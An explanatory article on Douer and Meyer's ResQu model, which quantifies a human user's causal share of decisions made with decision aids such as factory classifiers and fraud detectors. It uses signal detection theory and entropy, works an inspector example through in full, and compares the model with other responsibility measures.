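# Designing decision aids so that users take the responsibility the aid's capability warrants

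## Kinds of responsibility when a person decides with an aid

A decision aid is a system that classifies cases, gives warnings or recommends an action while the user makes the final choice. Examples include collision alerts in cars, fraud detectors in banks and software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans. Anyone who designs, buys or supervises such an aid has to know both how much of each decision should come from the user and how much actually does.

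A factory inspector is about the simplest case of a person deciding with an aid. A classifier measures each item on the line, and a lamp shows red if the item is probably defective and green if it is probably intact. The inspector looks at the item too, then accepts or rejects it. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) ran this task in a laboratory with rectangles instead of products. Forty per cent of the rectangles counted as defective, and these were longer on average.

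### Four meanings of one word

Suppose a defective item reaches a customer, and someone asks whether the inspector was responsible. Role responsibility means the duties that the factory assigns to the inspector and that the inspector must answer for, such as looking at each item, considering the lamp and deciding. The factory sets these duties in advance, and they stay the same however accurate the classifier is. Causal responsibility means what the inspector's own information and choices contribute to the outcome. An inspector who always presses the button that matches the lamp has no causal responsibility, because the same items would leave the factory if the lamp's signal controlled the reject chute directly.

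Legal responsibility concerns penalties and damages, and moral responsibility concerns blame and praise. Neither follows directly from causation. In an example from *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an article on criminal law, a running child shoves a visitor into a valuable vase, which breaks. The visitor helped to cause the breakage but is not to blame, because they had no control. A visitor who knocks over the vase is also blameless if they could not have known it was behind the door. Legal and moral responsibility also differ. Careless damage is often not a crime, while some British offences, such as causing pollution to enter controlled water, allow a conviction even if the person could not reasonably have known what was happening. *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (Vincent, 2010) distinguishes six kinds of responsibility and explains how they relate to one another.

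For decision aids, the most important gap is between role responsibility and causal responsibility. Sometimes users lack authority, as when an employer makes them answer for a process they may not change (a "responsibility-authority double bind"). But Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, point out that users can have full authority to overrule an aid and still make almost no difference to what happens. They recall a well-known example from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which an operator in an isolated room presses a button to authorise fire every time a light goes on. The operator approves every shot but has no information except the light.

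### Sensitivity, threshold and the four outcomes

Signal detection theory, the standard account of yes/no decisions on ambiguous evidence, explains how this is possible. It treats the inspector and the classifier as two detectors, each with a sensitivity and a threshold.

Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a detector separates the two kinds of case. Defective items measure longer on average, but lengths vary, so the bell curves for defective and intact items overlap. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. A detector with a d′ of 0 cannot separate the two kinds. With a d′ of 1, a cutoff halfway between the peaks puts 69 per cent of each kind on the correct side, and with a d′ of 2.3 it puts 87 per cent.

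The threshold is how strong the evidence must be before the detector reports a defect. It is usually measured by beta, which is how many times more likely a defective item is than an intact one to produce the measurement at the cutoff. At a beta of 1, the two are equally likely to produce it. At 0.03, the detector reports a defect even when an intact item is about thirty times more likely to produce the measurement, which makes sense only for someone who badly wants to avoid missing any defects.

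The best threshold depends on how common defects are and how heavily mistakes are penalized. Participants in the rectangle experiments gained one point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Judging an intact item correctly rather than incorrectly was therefore worth 2 points, and judging a defective item correctly was worth 3. The odds that an item was intact were 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The best threshold for an unaided inspector is these odds multiplied by the ratio of the two point values, or 1.5 × 2/3 = 1.

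Any yes/no decision can end in a correct alarm, a miss, a false alarm or a correct all-clear. The table gives the expected number of each for 1,000 items, 400 of them defective, based on the error rates that Douer and Meyer report for an aid with a d′ of 2.3 at two thresholds.

| | Threshold 1 | Threshold 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Defective item, red light (true positive) | 348 | 398 |
| Defective item, green light (false negative) | 52 | 2 |
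| Intact item, red light (false positive) | 78 | 390 |
| Intact item, green light (true negative) | 522 | 210 |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 51% |
| Negative predictive value | 91% | 99% |

The positive predictive value is the probability that an item is defective when the lamp is red. At a threshold of 1, the lamp turns red 426 times and 348 of those items are defective, so the value is 82 per cent. The negative predictive value is the probability that an item is sound when the lamp is green. The aid is equally sensitive in both columns, but at the low threshold a green light almost guarantees that the item is sound, while a red light only raises the chance of a defect from 40 per cent to 51.

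People easily forget that predictive values also depend on the rate of defects. If only 10 of 1,000 items are defective, the threshold-1 aid gives about 9 correct alarms and 129 false ones, so its positive predictive value falls to 6 per cent even though the aid has not changed.

Users can respond to the two kinds of output separately. Compliance means acting on an alarm, and reliance means refraining from action when the aid is silent or gives the all-clear. With the low-threshold aid, a sensible inspector would rely on green almost without checking but would examine the item closely before complying with red.

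Suppose a weak inspector, with a d′ of 1, uses the strong aid at a threshold of 1. After a red light the chance of a defect is 82 per cent instead of 40, so the inspector's own threshold should shift. By the same arithmetic as before, the inspector should accept a red-lit item only if its length is about seven times as likely for an intact item as for a defective one, and should reject a green-lit item only on equally strong evidence of a defect. Someone with a d′ of 1 rarely sees evidence that strong. A weak inspector who judged perfectly would overrule the aid on roughly 16 items in 1,000, correcting about nine of its 130 or so errors but reversing about six of its correct calls. The inspector can therefore add almost nothing to the aid's decisions, even though the factory has put the inspector in charge of every item.

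### Turning a contribution into a share

Counting overrides gives only a rough idea of the user's share of responsibility. Douer and Meyer use entropy, the measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict, and a two-headed coin has none. The entropy of any set of outcomes is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed.

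Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains once an observer knows something else. Suppose the lamp is red half the time and the inspector rejects half the items. An observer who cannot see the lamp has 1 bit of uncertainty about each decision, the same as for a coin toss. For an observer who can see it, the uncertainty is 0 bits if the inspector always follows the lamp, 1 bit if the inspector ignores it, and 0.47 bits if the inspector follows it nine times in ten, whatever its colour.

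The ResQu score is the uncertainty about the user's action that remains once the aid's output is known, divided by the total uncertainty about that action. It runs from 0, where the aid's output determines the user's action, to 1, where the user acts independently of it. The score can be much higher than the proportion of overrides, since a user who departs from the lamp one time in ten already scores near one half. Douer and Meyer calculate a score of 12 per cent for the weak inspector who has the strong aid and judges perfectly.

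### What it means for responsibility to match

That 12 per cent is an example of theoretical responsibility, the score of a user who combines the aid's output with their own information optimally. Real users may be far from this benchmark. Measured responsibility is the score computed from what users actually did. Subjective responsibility is how much users, or people judging them, think the user contributed or answers for, and researchers usually collect it with rating scales. A rating from 1 to 7 can't be converted into bits, so the useful comparison is whether ratings rise and fall with the other two measures.

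Responsibility is well matched when the share users take, the share they perceive and the duties that others assign to them each fit what they can add to the aid. A small share can be well matched. For example, a weak inspector may take about 12 per cent, realise that the classifier does most of the sorting, and answer for using the lamp carefully but not for every defect that slips through. The right share also depends on the user, so a designer cannot determine it from the aid's specification alone. The same classifier warrants 12 per cent from a weak inspector but 47 per cent from one whose sensitivity equals its own.

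Users take too much responsibility when they give their own judgement more weight than it deserves. In the first rectangle experiment, thirty weak inspectors using the strong aid took an average of 46 per cent of the responsibility, where 12 per cent was optimal. Their effective d′ with the aid was 2.0, against 2.3 for the aid alone. At a neutral threshold, that means about 84 correct decisions in 100 instead of 87, so they would have done better to follow the aid every time. Thirty new participants in a second experiment took 43 per cent under the same conditions. The participants were mostly engineering students doing a very simple task with instant feedback, so the size of the gap can't be assumed to hold in a hospital ward. The direction is easier to believe, because Douer and Meyer cite earlier experiments in which users, especially poor performers, also overrated their own ability.

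Users take too little responsibility when they follow an aid even though they have information that should change the decision, or could have found it by looking. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. One possible mechanism is diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task feel less responsible for it and unconsciously leave it to their co-workers. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, suggests that people can do the same when the co-worker is a machine.

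Douer and Meyer expect that users who correctly sense that they barely affect the outcome will either lose motivation or intervene more than they should. They also warn that an organisation that calls such users responsible exposes them to self-blame and unjustified liability. Other writers call people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame when a system fails. Outsiders can misjudge a user's part too. In a study reported in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated the responsibility of a driver, a car and its manufacturer on 100-point scales, and blamed drivers for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

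### Where the question came from

Engineering psychologists had been studying much of this under other names. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect, which correspond roughly to taking too little responsibility and taking too much. Lee and See connected both to trust, an attitude that guides reliance without fully determining it. They call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Their examples of distrust include paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. How much responsibility a user should take also depends on the user's own ability. Of two inspectors with the same accurate view of a classifier, the less able one may need to rely on it far more.

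In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that traditional ideas of responsibility fail for learning machines, because people no longer control how these machines behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents this as a matter of degree: the less people can control or intervene in what a technology does, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, replied that automated cars and military robots do not act on their own. People initiate, supervise and manage what these machines do, and he sees much less reason to worry about a gap. His reply suits decision aids well, since the user chooses every final action. Douer and Meyer use the phrase "responsibility gap" for the narrower problem of dividing causal responsibility between person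 and machine. A good measure of causal responsibility could solve that problem without resolving the moral one Matthias raised.

Policymakers demanded "meaningful human control", at first mainly over autonomous weapons. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and others wanted commanders and operators to have enough information to make conscious decisions and the ability to intervene. Similarly, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank can satisfy the wording by having an employee make the decision with the aid. Douer and Meyer argue that if the employee has no other information, the human share of causal responsibility will probably be minimal, and they consider some causal responsibility necessary for meaningful control.

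### Share and blame

Matching is an aim for designers, and a user with a low causal share can still be to blame. An inspector who copies the lamp all day without looking at an item has a measured share of zero but has neglected the job. An inspector who overrules the lamp on good evidence and turns out to be wrong may be blameless despite having a large part in the outcome. On Vincent's account, because most events have many causes, people need to know each person's duties before they can fairly single out one contributor.

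Causal contribution still matters in court. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) describes comparative responsibility, a doctrine under which courts divide damages among the parties in proportion to what each contributed. But the ResQu score is an average over many decisions and cannot be computed for a single decision that went wrong.

According to *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, a person can be answerable for an outcome without being liable for it. This distinction fits the inspector better than any single number. The plant manager may fairly ask why a defective item went out, because deciding on that item was the inspector's job. The inspector can answer that the light was green, that green is right nine times in ten, and that the item looked ordinary. If that is true and the inspector did look, the answer is probably sufficient.

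## Calculating the user's share of a decision

The weak inspector's 12 per cent comes from Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model, a calculation that can be done in one spreadsheet. Its inputs are how common defects are, what each kind of mistake costs, how well the inspector and the aid each distinguish defective items from intact ones, and the aid's threshold.

### Four stages and one ratio

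The model splits a joint task into four stages, following an older scheme by Parasuraman and colleagues for describing automation. The person and the machine first acquire information, as when the inspector looks at the item and the classifier measures it. Each then analyses that information to judge how likely a defect is, and each selects an action. In the last stage, one action takes effect. Designs differ in which results the person and the machine can pass to each other. In the factory, the only link between them is the lamp, and the inspector's button alone determines what happens to the item. In a car with automatic emergency braking, the machine can override the driver at the last stage.

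The general formula allows any number of states of the world, measurements and actions. Let Y₁ to Yₘ stand for the aid's measurements, Yₐ for its analysis, Yₛ for the action it selects, and Z for the action that finally takes effect. With H for entropy and a vertical bar for "given", the ResQu score is

H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

This is the same ratio as before, except that the observer now knows everything the aid measured, inferred and recommended. Douer and Meyer assume that no random noise arises inside the combined system, so any remaining uncertainty must come from the user.

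With a lamp of two colours and a choice of two actions, the formula shrinks. The final action is simply the user's action, X, and the aid's output is the lamp's colour, Y:

H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H(X, Y) is the joint entropy, the uncertainty about colour and action together. Subtracting the uncertainty about the colour leaves the uncertainty about the action once the colour is known. The score equals 1 minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient, an older measure of how well one variable predicts another, so anyone whose statistics software reports that coefficient can easily calculate the score. The general formula also conditions on the classifier's raw measurement, which the lamp does not show. Douer and Meyer leave this measurement out of the short form, and including it in the factory example would lower the score by less than two percentage points.

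The short form is misprinted in two 2019 papers. Douer and Meyer's account of the rectangle experiments and Douer, Redlich and Meyer's *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* both print the last numerator as H(X, Y) − H(X), which instead measures the uncertainty about the lamp once the action is known. The error barely changes the result in the 12 per cent example, because the lamp and the action have almost the same entropy. But for an aid with a very low threshold, for which Douer and Meyer report 73 per cent, the misprinted formula would give 48 per cent.

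Douer and Meyer use entropy because a designer needs to know what the user will contribute on average, over many future cases in which both person and machine sometimes err. They rejected an existing measure of causal responsibility for design work because it is deterministic and applies to a single past event. That measure takes a known set of actions and finds the fewest changes, mainly to other people's actions, that would make a given person's action decisive. If that number is N, the person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1). In a committee vote of eleven to nil, five other members would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the matter, so each voter's responsibility is one sixth.

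### The weak inspector, worked in full

The factory's figures are the same as before. 40 per cent of items are defective. A correct decision earns 1 point, a false alarm loses 1 and a miss loses 2. The inspector has a d′ of 1, and the aid has a d′ of 2.3 and a beta of 1.

In a laboratory the experimenter sets the two sensitivities. Elsewhere someone has to estimate them, and Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the conversion from observed rates. It uses z-scores: the z-score of a proportion is the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it. Then

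d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

ln beta = −½ × [z(hit rate)² − z(false-alarm rate)²]

Suppose an inspector works without the lamp on items whose true condition the plant already knows, and rejects 69 per cent of the defective ones and 31 per cent of the intact ones. The z-scores are 0.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 1 and beta is 1. A classifier that catches 69 per cent of defective items but falsely flags 7 per cent of intact ones has z-scores of 0.50 and −1.48. Its d′ is about 2.0 and its beta about 2.6, so it distinguishes defective items from intact ones better than the inspector does, and it requires stronger evidence before it turns red.

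**The aid's error rates.** With zero set halfway between the two bell curves, defective items average +d′/2 and intact items average −d′/2. The cutoff is at (ln beta)/d′, which is 0 when beta is 1. For the aid, defective items average 1.15 standard deviations above that cutoff, so it catches 87.5 per cent of them. By symmetry, it gives a false alarm on 12.5 per cent of intact items.

Out of 1,000 items, 425 get a red light (350 defective, 75 intact) and 575 get a green light (50 defective, 525 intact). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a defect is 0.82 after red and 0.087 after green.

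The inspector's threshold after each signal is the updated odds that an item is intact, multiplied by the same payoff ratio as before, 2/3. After red, the odds are 0.18 to 0.82, so the threshold is 0.143. After green, they are 0.913 to 0.087, so the threshold is 7.0. Dividing the natural logarithm of each threshold by the inspector's own d′ of 1 gives cutoffs of −1.95 from the midpoint after red and +1.95 after green.

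Those cutoffs are far from the midpoint. After a red light, the ideal inspector accepts an item only if it looks shorter than a point 1.95 standard deviations below the midpoint, but the average intact item is only half a standard deviation below the midpoint. The inspector therefore rejects 92.6 per cent of the intact items that get a red light, along with 99.3 per cent of the defective ones. After a green light, the inspector accepts 99.3 per cent of the intact items and 92.6 per cent of the defective ones.

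Multiplying these rates by the counts gives the joint table, which lists the probability of each pairing of colour and action. For example, red and reject occur together in 417 of 1,000 items (99.3 per cent of 350 plus 92.6 per cent of 75).

| | Inspector rejects | Inspector accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0.4169 | 0.0081 | 0.4250 |
| Green light | 0.0075 | 0.5675 | 0.5750 |
| Total | 0.4244 | 0.5756 | 1 |

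The inspector rejects with probability 0.981 after red and 0.013 after green.

The four cells inside the table have a joint entropy of 1.0994 bits. The entropy of the lamp's colour, from the right-hand column, is 0.9837 bits, and the entropy of the inspector's action, from the bottom row, is 0.9835 bits. Once the colour is known, the remaining uncertainty about the action is 1.0994 − 0.9837 = 0.1157 bits. Dividing this by the action's entropy gives the inspector's share of the decision, 0.1157 / 0.9835 = 0.118, or about 12 per cent.

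A lamp wired straight to the reject chute would earn the factory about 700 points per 1,000 items. Putting the ideal weak inspector at the button would raise the total to about 707 and the d′ of the whole arrangement from 2.30 to 2.33.

### What moves the score

The thresholds show why a weak user should defer so heavily. On a logarithmic scale, evidence from independent sources adds up. In the factory example, a red light adds 1.95 units of evidence for a defect, and a green light adds 1.95 units against. The evidence from an item's length equals the inspector's d′ multiplied by the length's distance from the midpoint in standard deviations. With a d′ of 1, a length must be more than 1.95 standard deviations from the midpoint to outweigh the light, and few are. With a d′ of 2.3, the threshold is only 0.85. Intact items average 1.15 standard deviations below the midpoint for this inspector,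 who would therefore rightly overrule the light on about 62 per cent of its false alarms, and the score rises to 47 per cent.

The lamp's worth depends only on the aid. Meyer and Kuchar point out that the best gap between the user's two thresholds, measured in logarithms, does not change with the user's own sensitivity or the payoffs. Payoffs and prevalence shift both thresholds together. The lamp is less informative when the classifier is less sensitive. With a d′ of 1, a colour is worth 0.81 units instead of 1.95, and the optimal share is 69 per cent for the weak inspector and 87 per cent for the strong inspector.

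Douer and Meyer prove that these effects hold generally. The score falls steadily as the aid becomes more sensitive and rises steadily as the user does. In their proof, a more sensitive user keeps the same two thresholds, but the corresponding cutoffs lie closer together, so the lamp's colour affects the user's action less. A more sensitive aid makes each colour more conclusive, until the user rejects nearly everything red and accepts nearly everything green. At that point the colour determines the action, so no uncertainty remains in the numerator.

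As the aid's sensitivity (d′) becomes many times the user's, the user's score approaches 0. Douer and Meyer also claim that the score approaches 1 as the ratio of the aid's d′ to the user's shrinks towards zero, reasoning that the user's action becomes independent of the aid. This is true if the ratio shrinks because the aid becomes useless, but not if the user becomes perfect while the aid keeps some skill. The two would still agree more often than chance because both respond to the same defects, so an observer who saw the lamp could partly predict the user's action. In the factory example, an inspector who never made a mistake would score 89 per cent when working with an aid with a d′ of 1.

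The ratio of the aid's sensitivity to the user's gives a useful first estimate of the user's share. Douer and Meyer computed scores for sensitivities from 0.6 to 3, with events making up 20 per cent of cases and both the user and the aid using the threshold that suits that rate, a value of about 2.7. When the aid was more than twice as sensitive as the user, the user's share fell below 20 per cent. When it was more than three times as sensitive, the share was close to zero. When it was less than one third as sensitive, the user had nearly the whole share.

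When the user and the aid are equally sensitive, the user's share depends on how sensitive they both are. Douer and Meyer put it at 40 to 60 per cent when both are good and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor. A poor aid gives even a poor user little useful information, so the user has to rely on their own observation. When both are good, each provides useful information and the decision draws on both. The 40 to 60 per cent range is only rough, since the formulas give about one third when both sensitivities are 3, the top of the scale.

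A high share therefore does not imply a good decision. Two detectors with a d′ of 1 leave the user with most of the responsibility and a combined sensitivity of only about 1.3. For a quick estimate of what a pair can achieve together, Meyer and Kuchar fitted an approximation to their computed results:

combined d′ ≈ √(user's d′² + aid's d′² − 0.3 × user's d′ × aid's d′)

It describes the best case, with the aid's threshold tuned for the pair and the user weighing the lamp correctly. A user with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 2 can reach about 2.06 by their exact method, which is hardly better than the aid alone. The gain is largest when the two are about equally good. (The 2019 account of the rectangle experiments also misprints this formula, with both sensitivities squared in the last term. For the weak inspector and the strong aid that version gives 2.17, which is less than the aid's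 own 2.3 and so cannot be the best the pair can do.)

### Assumptions behind the number

Calculating the ratio of entropies requires only the joint distribution of the aid's outputs and the user's actions, whether or not the user is rational. The assumption of rationality is needed only to predict that distribution. The theoretical score is for a user who knows the prevalence, the payoffs and the aid's hit and false-alarm rates, and who always picks the action with the higher expected value. This user still does not know which particular alarms are false.

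Designers can relax this assumption in the same spreadsheet. If the weak inspector believes the aid's d′ is 1.8 when it is really 2.3, the cutoffs move in from 1.95 to 1.49, while the lamp's true error rates stay the same. The predicted share roughly doubles, to 25 per cent. Douer and Meyer suggest this kind of calculation for users who underrate an aid or overrate themselves.

The calculation also assumes that, among items of the same kind, the user's errors are unrelated to the aid's, which is harder to check. This is plausible if the classifier weighs an item while the inspector looks at its surface. It is much less plausible if both use the same photograph, because a misleading shadow can cause both to err. The inspector's judgment then usually contributes less than the calculation assumes, so the user's calculated share is too high.

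The model also assumes that each user's sensitivity stays the same whatever the lamp shows. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment whose results suggest that it changes, because people may look more carefully once an alert has sounded. If data exist, the designer can easily correct for this by measuring the user's d′ separately after red and after green, and using the matching value when converting each threshold to a cutoff.

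The calculation also requires stable conditions, because entropy describes long-run frequencies. A score that combines an inspector's first morning with their hundredth doesn't describe either accurately. Douer and Meyer advise limiting the calculation to stable periods where possible. In the rectangle experiments, they counted only the second fifty trials with each aid, after the participants had practised. For a system that keeps changing, they suggest repeating the calculation over time to see whether the values settle.

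The model also leaves out time pressure. It gives the same score to an operator who must approve each action and to one who can only veto it within a few seconds, provided both have the same information and use it in the same way. But the second operator may run out of time before they finish looking. The score assumes that the designer and the user value outcomes alike, so that the aid's threshold suits them both. A weak user should take a much larger share of the decision when a sensitive aid's threshold is far from their own.

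### When the inputs are guesses

Few organisations know an inspector's d′ to one decimal place. Douer and Meyer recommend a sensitivity analysis, which means varying the inputs within their plausible ranges and recording how much the score changes. Varying one input at a time is the best way to begin, because it shows which guess affects the score most. The table does this for the weak inspector.

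| Input changed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Inspector's d′ is 0.5 | under 1% |
| Inspector's d′ is 1.5 | 31% |
| Aid's d′ is 1.8 | 28% |
| Aid's d′ is 2.8 | 4% |
| Defect rate is 20%, and the aid's threshold is reset to suit it | 11% |
| Defect rate is 20%, and the aid's threshold stays at 1 | 23% |
| A miss loses 4 points, and the aid's threshold stays at 1 | 16% |

The two sensitivities affect the inspector's proper share most. Halving the defect rate barely changes that share if the factory retunes the aid, which agrees with Douer and Meyer's finding that their conclusions hold for other prevalences and payoffs as long as these are the same for the person and the machine. If the factory keeps the old threshold, the same fall in defects nearly doubles the share. A change in the defect rate is therefore a reason to check the aid's settings before recalculating anything else.

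Errors in the two estimates can also combine. The score is 50 per cent if the inspector's true d′ is 1.5 and the aid's is 1.8, but practically zero if they are 0.5 and 2.8. A factory with estimates this uncertain doesn't yet know whether its inspector should contribute half of the decision or almost none of it.

A small test can be expected to produce errors of about that size. If an inspector with a d′ of 1 judges 100 items unaided, 40 of them defective, chance alone gives the estimate a margin of error of roughly ±0.5 at the 95 per cent confidence level. Reducing the margin to ±0.1 would take close to 2,800 items. With the other inputs as given, the score would then lie between about 8 and 16 per cent. That much precision is seldom necessary. To decide whether the inspector makes a real difference, it may be enough to establish that the aid is at least twice as sensitive as the inspector.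 Douer and Meyer note that the ratio of the two sensitivities often matters more than their exact values.

Another approach is to ask how wrong a guess would have to be before the best action changed. The Israeli dairy that Douer and colleagues studied suits this approach. When a sensor there signals that a milk tank is empty, a control-room operator starts an automatic detergent flush. Occasionally the sensor short-circuits and reports a full tank as empty. The plant's records showed 4.8 true alerts per tank per day and about one false alert a month across all thirty tanks, so 99.975 per cent of alerts were correct. There were no records of how well the operators knew a tank's state without the sensor, but they estimated that they would be right nine times out of ten, mostly by remembering when they had last filled it.

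Flushing a full tank cost 5,040 shekels on average, and climbing up to check an empty one cost 750 in lost production. After an alert, the probability that the tank is empty is 99.8 per cent even if the operator believes it is full. Flushing then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for checking, so the operator should flush. The operator should also flush if the tank seems empty, and is not allowed to flush without an alert. The sensor's output therefore always determines the best action, and the score is zero.

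The figure of nine in ten was only a guess, but checking would become worthwhile only if operators judged the tanks correctly about 99.8 per cent of the time, or if false alerts or the cost of spoiled milk were more than sixty times higher. None of these is a plausible error in the average. However, a full tank lasts about four hours, so an operator who clearly remembers filling one an hour ago may well be 99.8 per cent sure about it, and should go and look. An analyst who expects many such alerts should calculate them separately, using an estimate of how often operators are right in those cases.

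## What the score leaves out

The ResQu score depends only on how often each action follows each output of the aid, so it does not measure how good the user's decisions are.

### Independence without skill

An inspector who tosses a coin for each item, without looking at the item or the lamp, scores 1, the highest possible value, because the lamp's colour gives no information about the coin. With the usual payoffs, the factory loses 200 points per 1,000 items, whereas a lamp wired to the reject chute would have earned 700. A weak inspector who ignored the lamp but judged each item would earn 260 points, yet would score slightly lower than the coin-tosser, at 0.94. The inspector and the lamp both respond to real defects, so the lamp's colour partly predicts the inspector's decisions.

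A score of 0 is just as ambiguous. An inspector who always copies the lamp scores 0 and earns 700 points. One who always does the opposite loses 1,100 points but also scores 0, because the lamp still determines every action.

Readers should compare a measured score with the theoretical one, and Douer and Meyer offer their model as one additional tool for comparing designs. A gap between the two scores, such as a measured 100 per cent beside an optimal 12 per cent, reveals a problem, but a user can match the theoretical score without any skill. An ideal weak inspector overrules the lamp on about 16 items in 1,000. An inspector who overruled it on 16 items picked at random would also score about 12 per cent, but would earn about 670 points instead of 707.

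### One override in 2,000 cases

Suppose a bank's fraud detector flags half of all transfers. An employee blocks 999 of every 1,000 flagged transfers and lets everything else through. The total uncertainty about the employee's action is about 1 bit, and about 0.0057 bits remain once the detector's output is known, so the score is about 0.6 per cent. The one transfer in 2,000 that the employee allows despite a flag may be a hospital's payroll, and blocking it may have been the worst mistake the bank could make. The score would be the same if the transfer were a five-pound refund, or a real fraud that the employee should have stopped.

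Stakes affect the theoretical score only through the user's thresholds. An ideal user overrides more readily when false alarms do more harm, but once the rate of overrides is fixed, the value of each override does not affect the score.

An analyst can partly answer this objection by calculating a separate score for the cases that matter most. Suppose four transfers in every 2,000 are hospital payrolls, the detector flags two of them, and the employee releases one of the two. Within that group the employee's score is 62 per cent. The analyst has to define the group before seeing the results, because almost any user can look decisive in a group chosen afterwards.

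### The expert who agrees

Suppose an inspector never makes a mistake and rejects exactly the 400 defective items in every 1,000. With the factory's present classifier, which has a d′ of 2.3, this inspector scores 55 per cent. If the factory buys a classifier with a d′ of 4, the score falls to 16 per cent, and with a d′ of 6 it falls below 2 per cent, even though the inspector still rejects the same items. A colleague who knows nothing and copies the classifier with a d′ of 6 scores 0, but their decisions differ on only one or two items in 1,000.

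Douer and Meyer set out to measure the user's unique contribution, and their formula credits the aid with everything the two have in common. That is a convention rather than a finding. A factory with a nearly perfect classifier would have little need for an inspector, but a perfect inspector would also leave it with little need for the classifier. In their later work on single past events, they use a measure that gives one half when the user's own information and the aid's lead to the same probabilities. They also advise analysts to report its numerator and denominator as well as the ratio.

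A test with the lamp switched off distinguishes the expert from the copier. The expert still earns 1,000 points, while the copier can only guess and loses about 200.

### The engineer behind the lamp

Suppose the engineer who maintains the classifier lowers its threshold from 1 to 0.03, so that the lamp turns red for nearly four items in five. The weak inspector's optimal share rises from 12 to 73 per cent, while the most that the inspector and the lamp can earn together falls from 707 points to about 420. The engineer has changed the result by almost 290 points, compared with the 7 that the inspector added at the old setting, but has no share in the score. The other 88 per cent at the old setting wasn't simply the machine's either, since people chose, set and maintained the classifier.

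Because the threshold is an input to the model, an analyst can calculate how much difference the engineer made, but deciding who should answer for it takes other rules. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) propose some for systems in which a model decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. They compare each error with what would have happened if the person had decided everything. If the person would have got the case right, they assign the error to the model and to whoever designed the flagging. If the person would have got it wrong too, they assign the error to the person if the case was flagged, and to the model and the designer if it wasn't. These rules are stipulations, and applying them requires a good guess about what the person would have done, but they can assign responsibility to the designer,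 which a score calculated from lamp colours and button presses cannot do.

### Other measures of contribution

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), the fraction that Douer and Meyer rejected for design work. N is the fewest changes to the rest of the situation that would make the person's act decisive. A voter on the winning side therefore has a responsibility of 1/6 in an 11–0 vote, where five other votes would have to change, and 1 in a 6–5 vote, where none would.

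In the factory, the inspector's button alone decides what happens to an item. N is therefore 0, and the inspector's degree of responsibility is always 1, even when the inspector copies the lamp. In that case the lamp's degree is also 1, because the inspector would have acted differently if the lamp had shown a different colour. The degrees need not add up to 1 because they are not shares.

The measure is more informative when one party backs up another. In an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. Suzy's degree of responsibility is one half because one change, Billy not throwing, would make her throw decisive. Billy's is zero. If a driver brakes just before the automatic brake would have, the driver's degree of responsibility for avoiding the crash is likewise one half. *Cause, Responsibility,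 and Blame* (2014) points out that such results depend on which alternatives the analyst's model allows.

Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they knew. If ten marksmen fire and only one rifle is loaded, but none of them knows which, the marksman with the loaded rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of one tenth. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, object that these definitions leave out utility, alternative actions and intention. Their measure of blameworthiness starts with how much the person believed an alternative would have reduced the chance of harm, then discounts that amount by the alternative's cost. Suppose an inspector passes a green-lit item with an 8.7 per cent chance of being defective.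 Dismantling it would have revealed any defect, but at an extra cost of 40 on a scale where 50 would be a complete excuse. The inspector's blameworthiness is 0.087 × (50 − 40)/50, or about 0.02.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the usual tool for dividing credit or blame for a joint result. It averages what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use it because individual measures can fail in groups. If each of 100 fishermen correctly believes that the lake's fish stock will collapse whatever he does, each has almost no individual blame for a collapse that they plainly caused together. Friedenberg and Halpern first calculate the group's blame, which depends on how hard it would have been to coordinate, and then use the Shapley value to divide it among the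 members.

The same method works for the factory. With neither inspector nor lamp, the best policy loses 200 points. The weak inspector alone earns 260, the lamp alone 700, and the two together 707. The inspector adds 460 points when added before the lamp and 7 when added after it. The average, about 234, is 26 per cent of the joint gain of 907. An inspector who never errs, paired with the classifier whose d′ is 6, gets credit for about half the joint gain, which is a fairer description of what an expert who agrees with the aid contributes.

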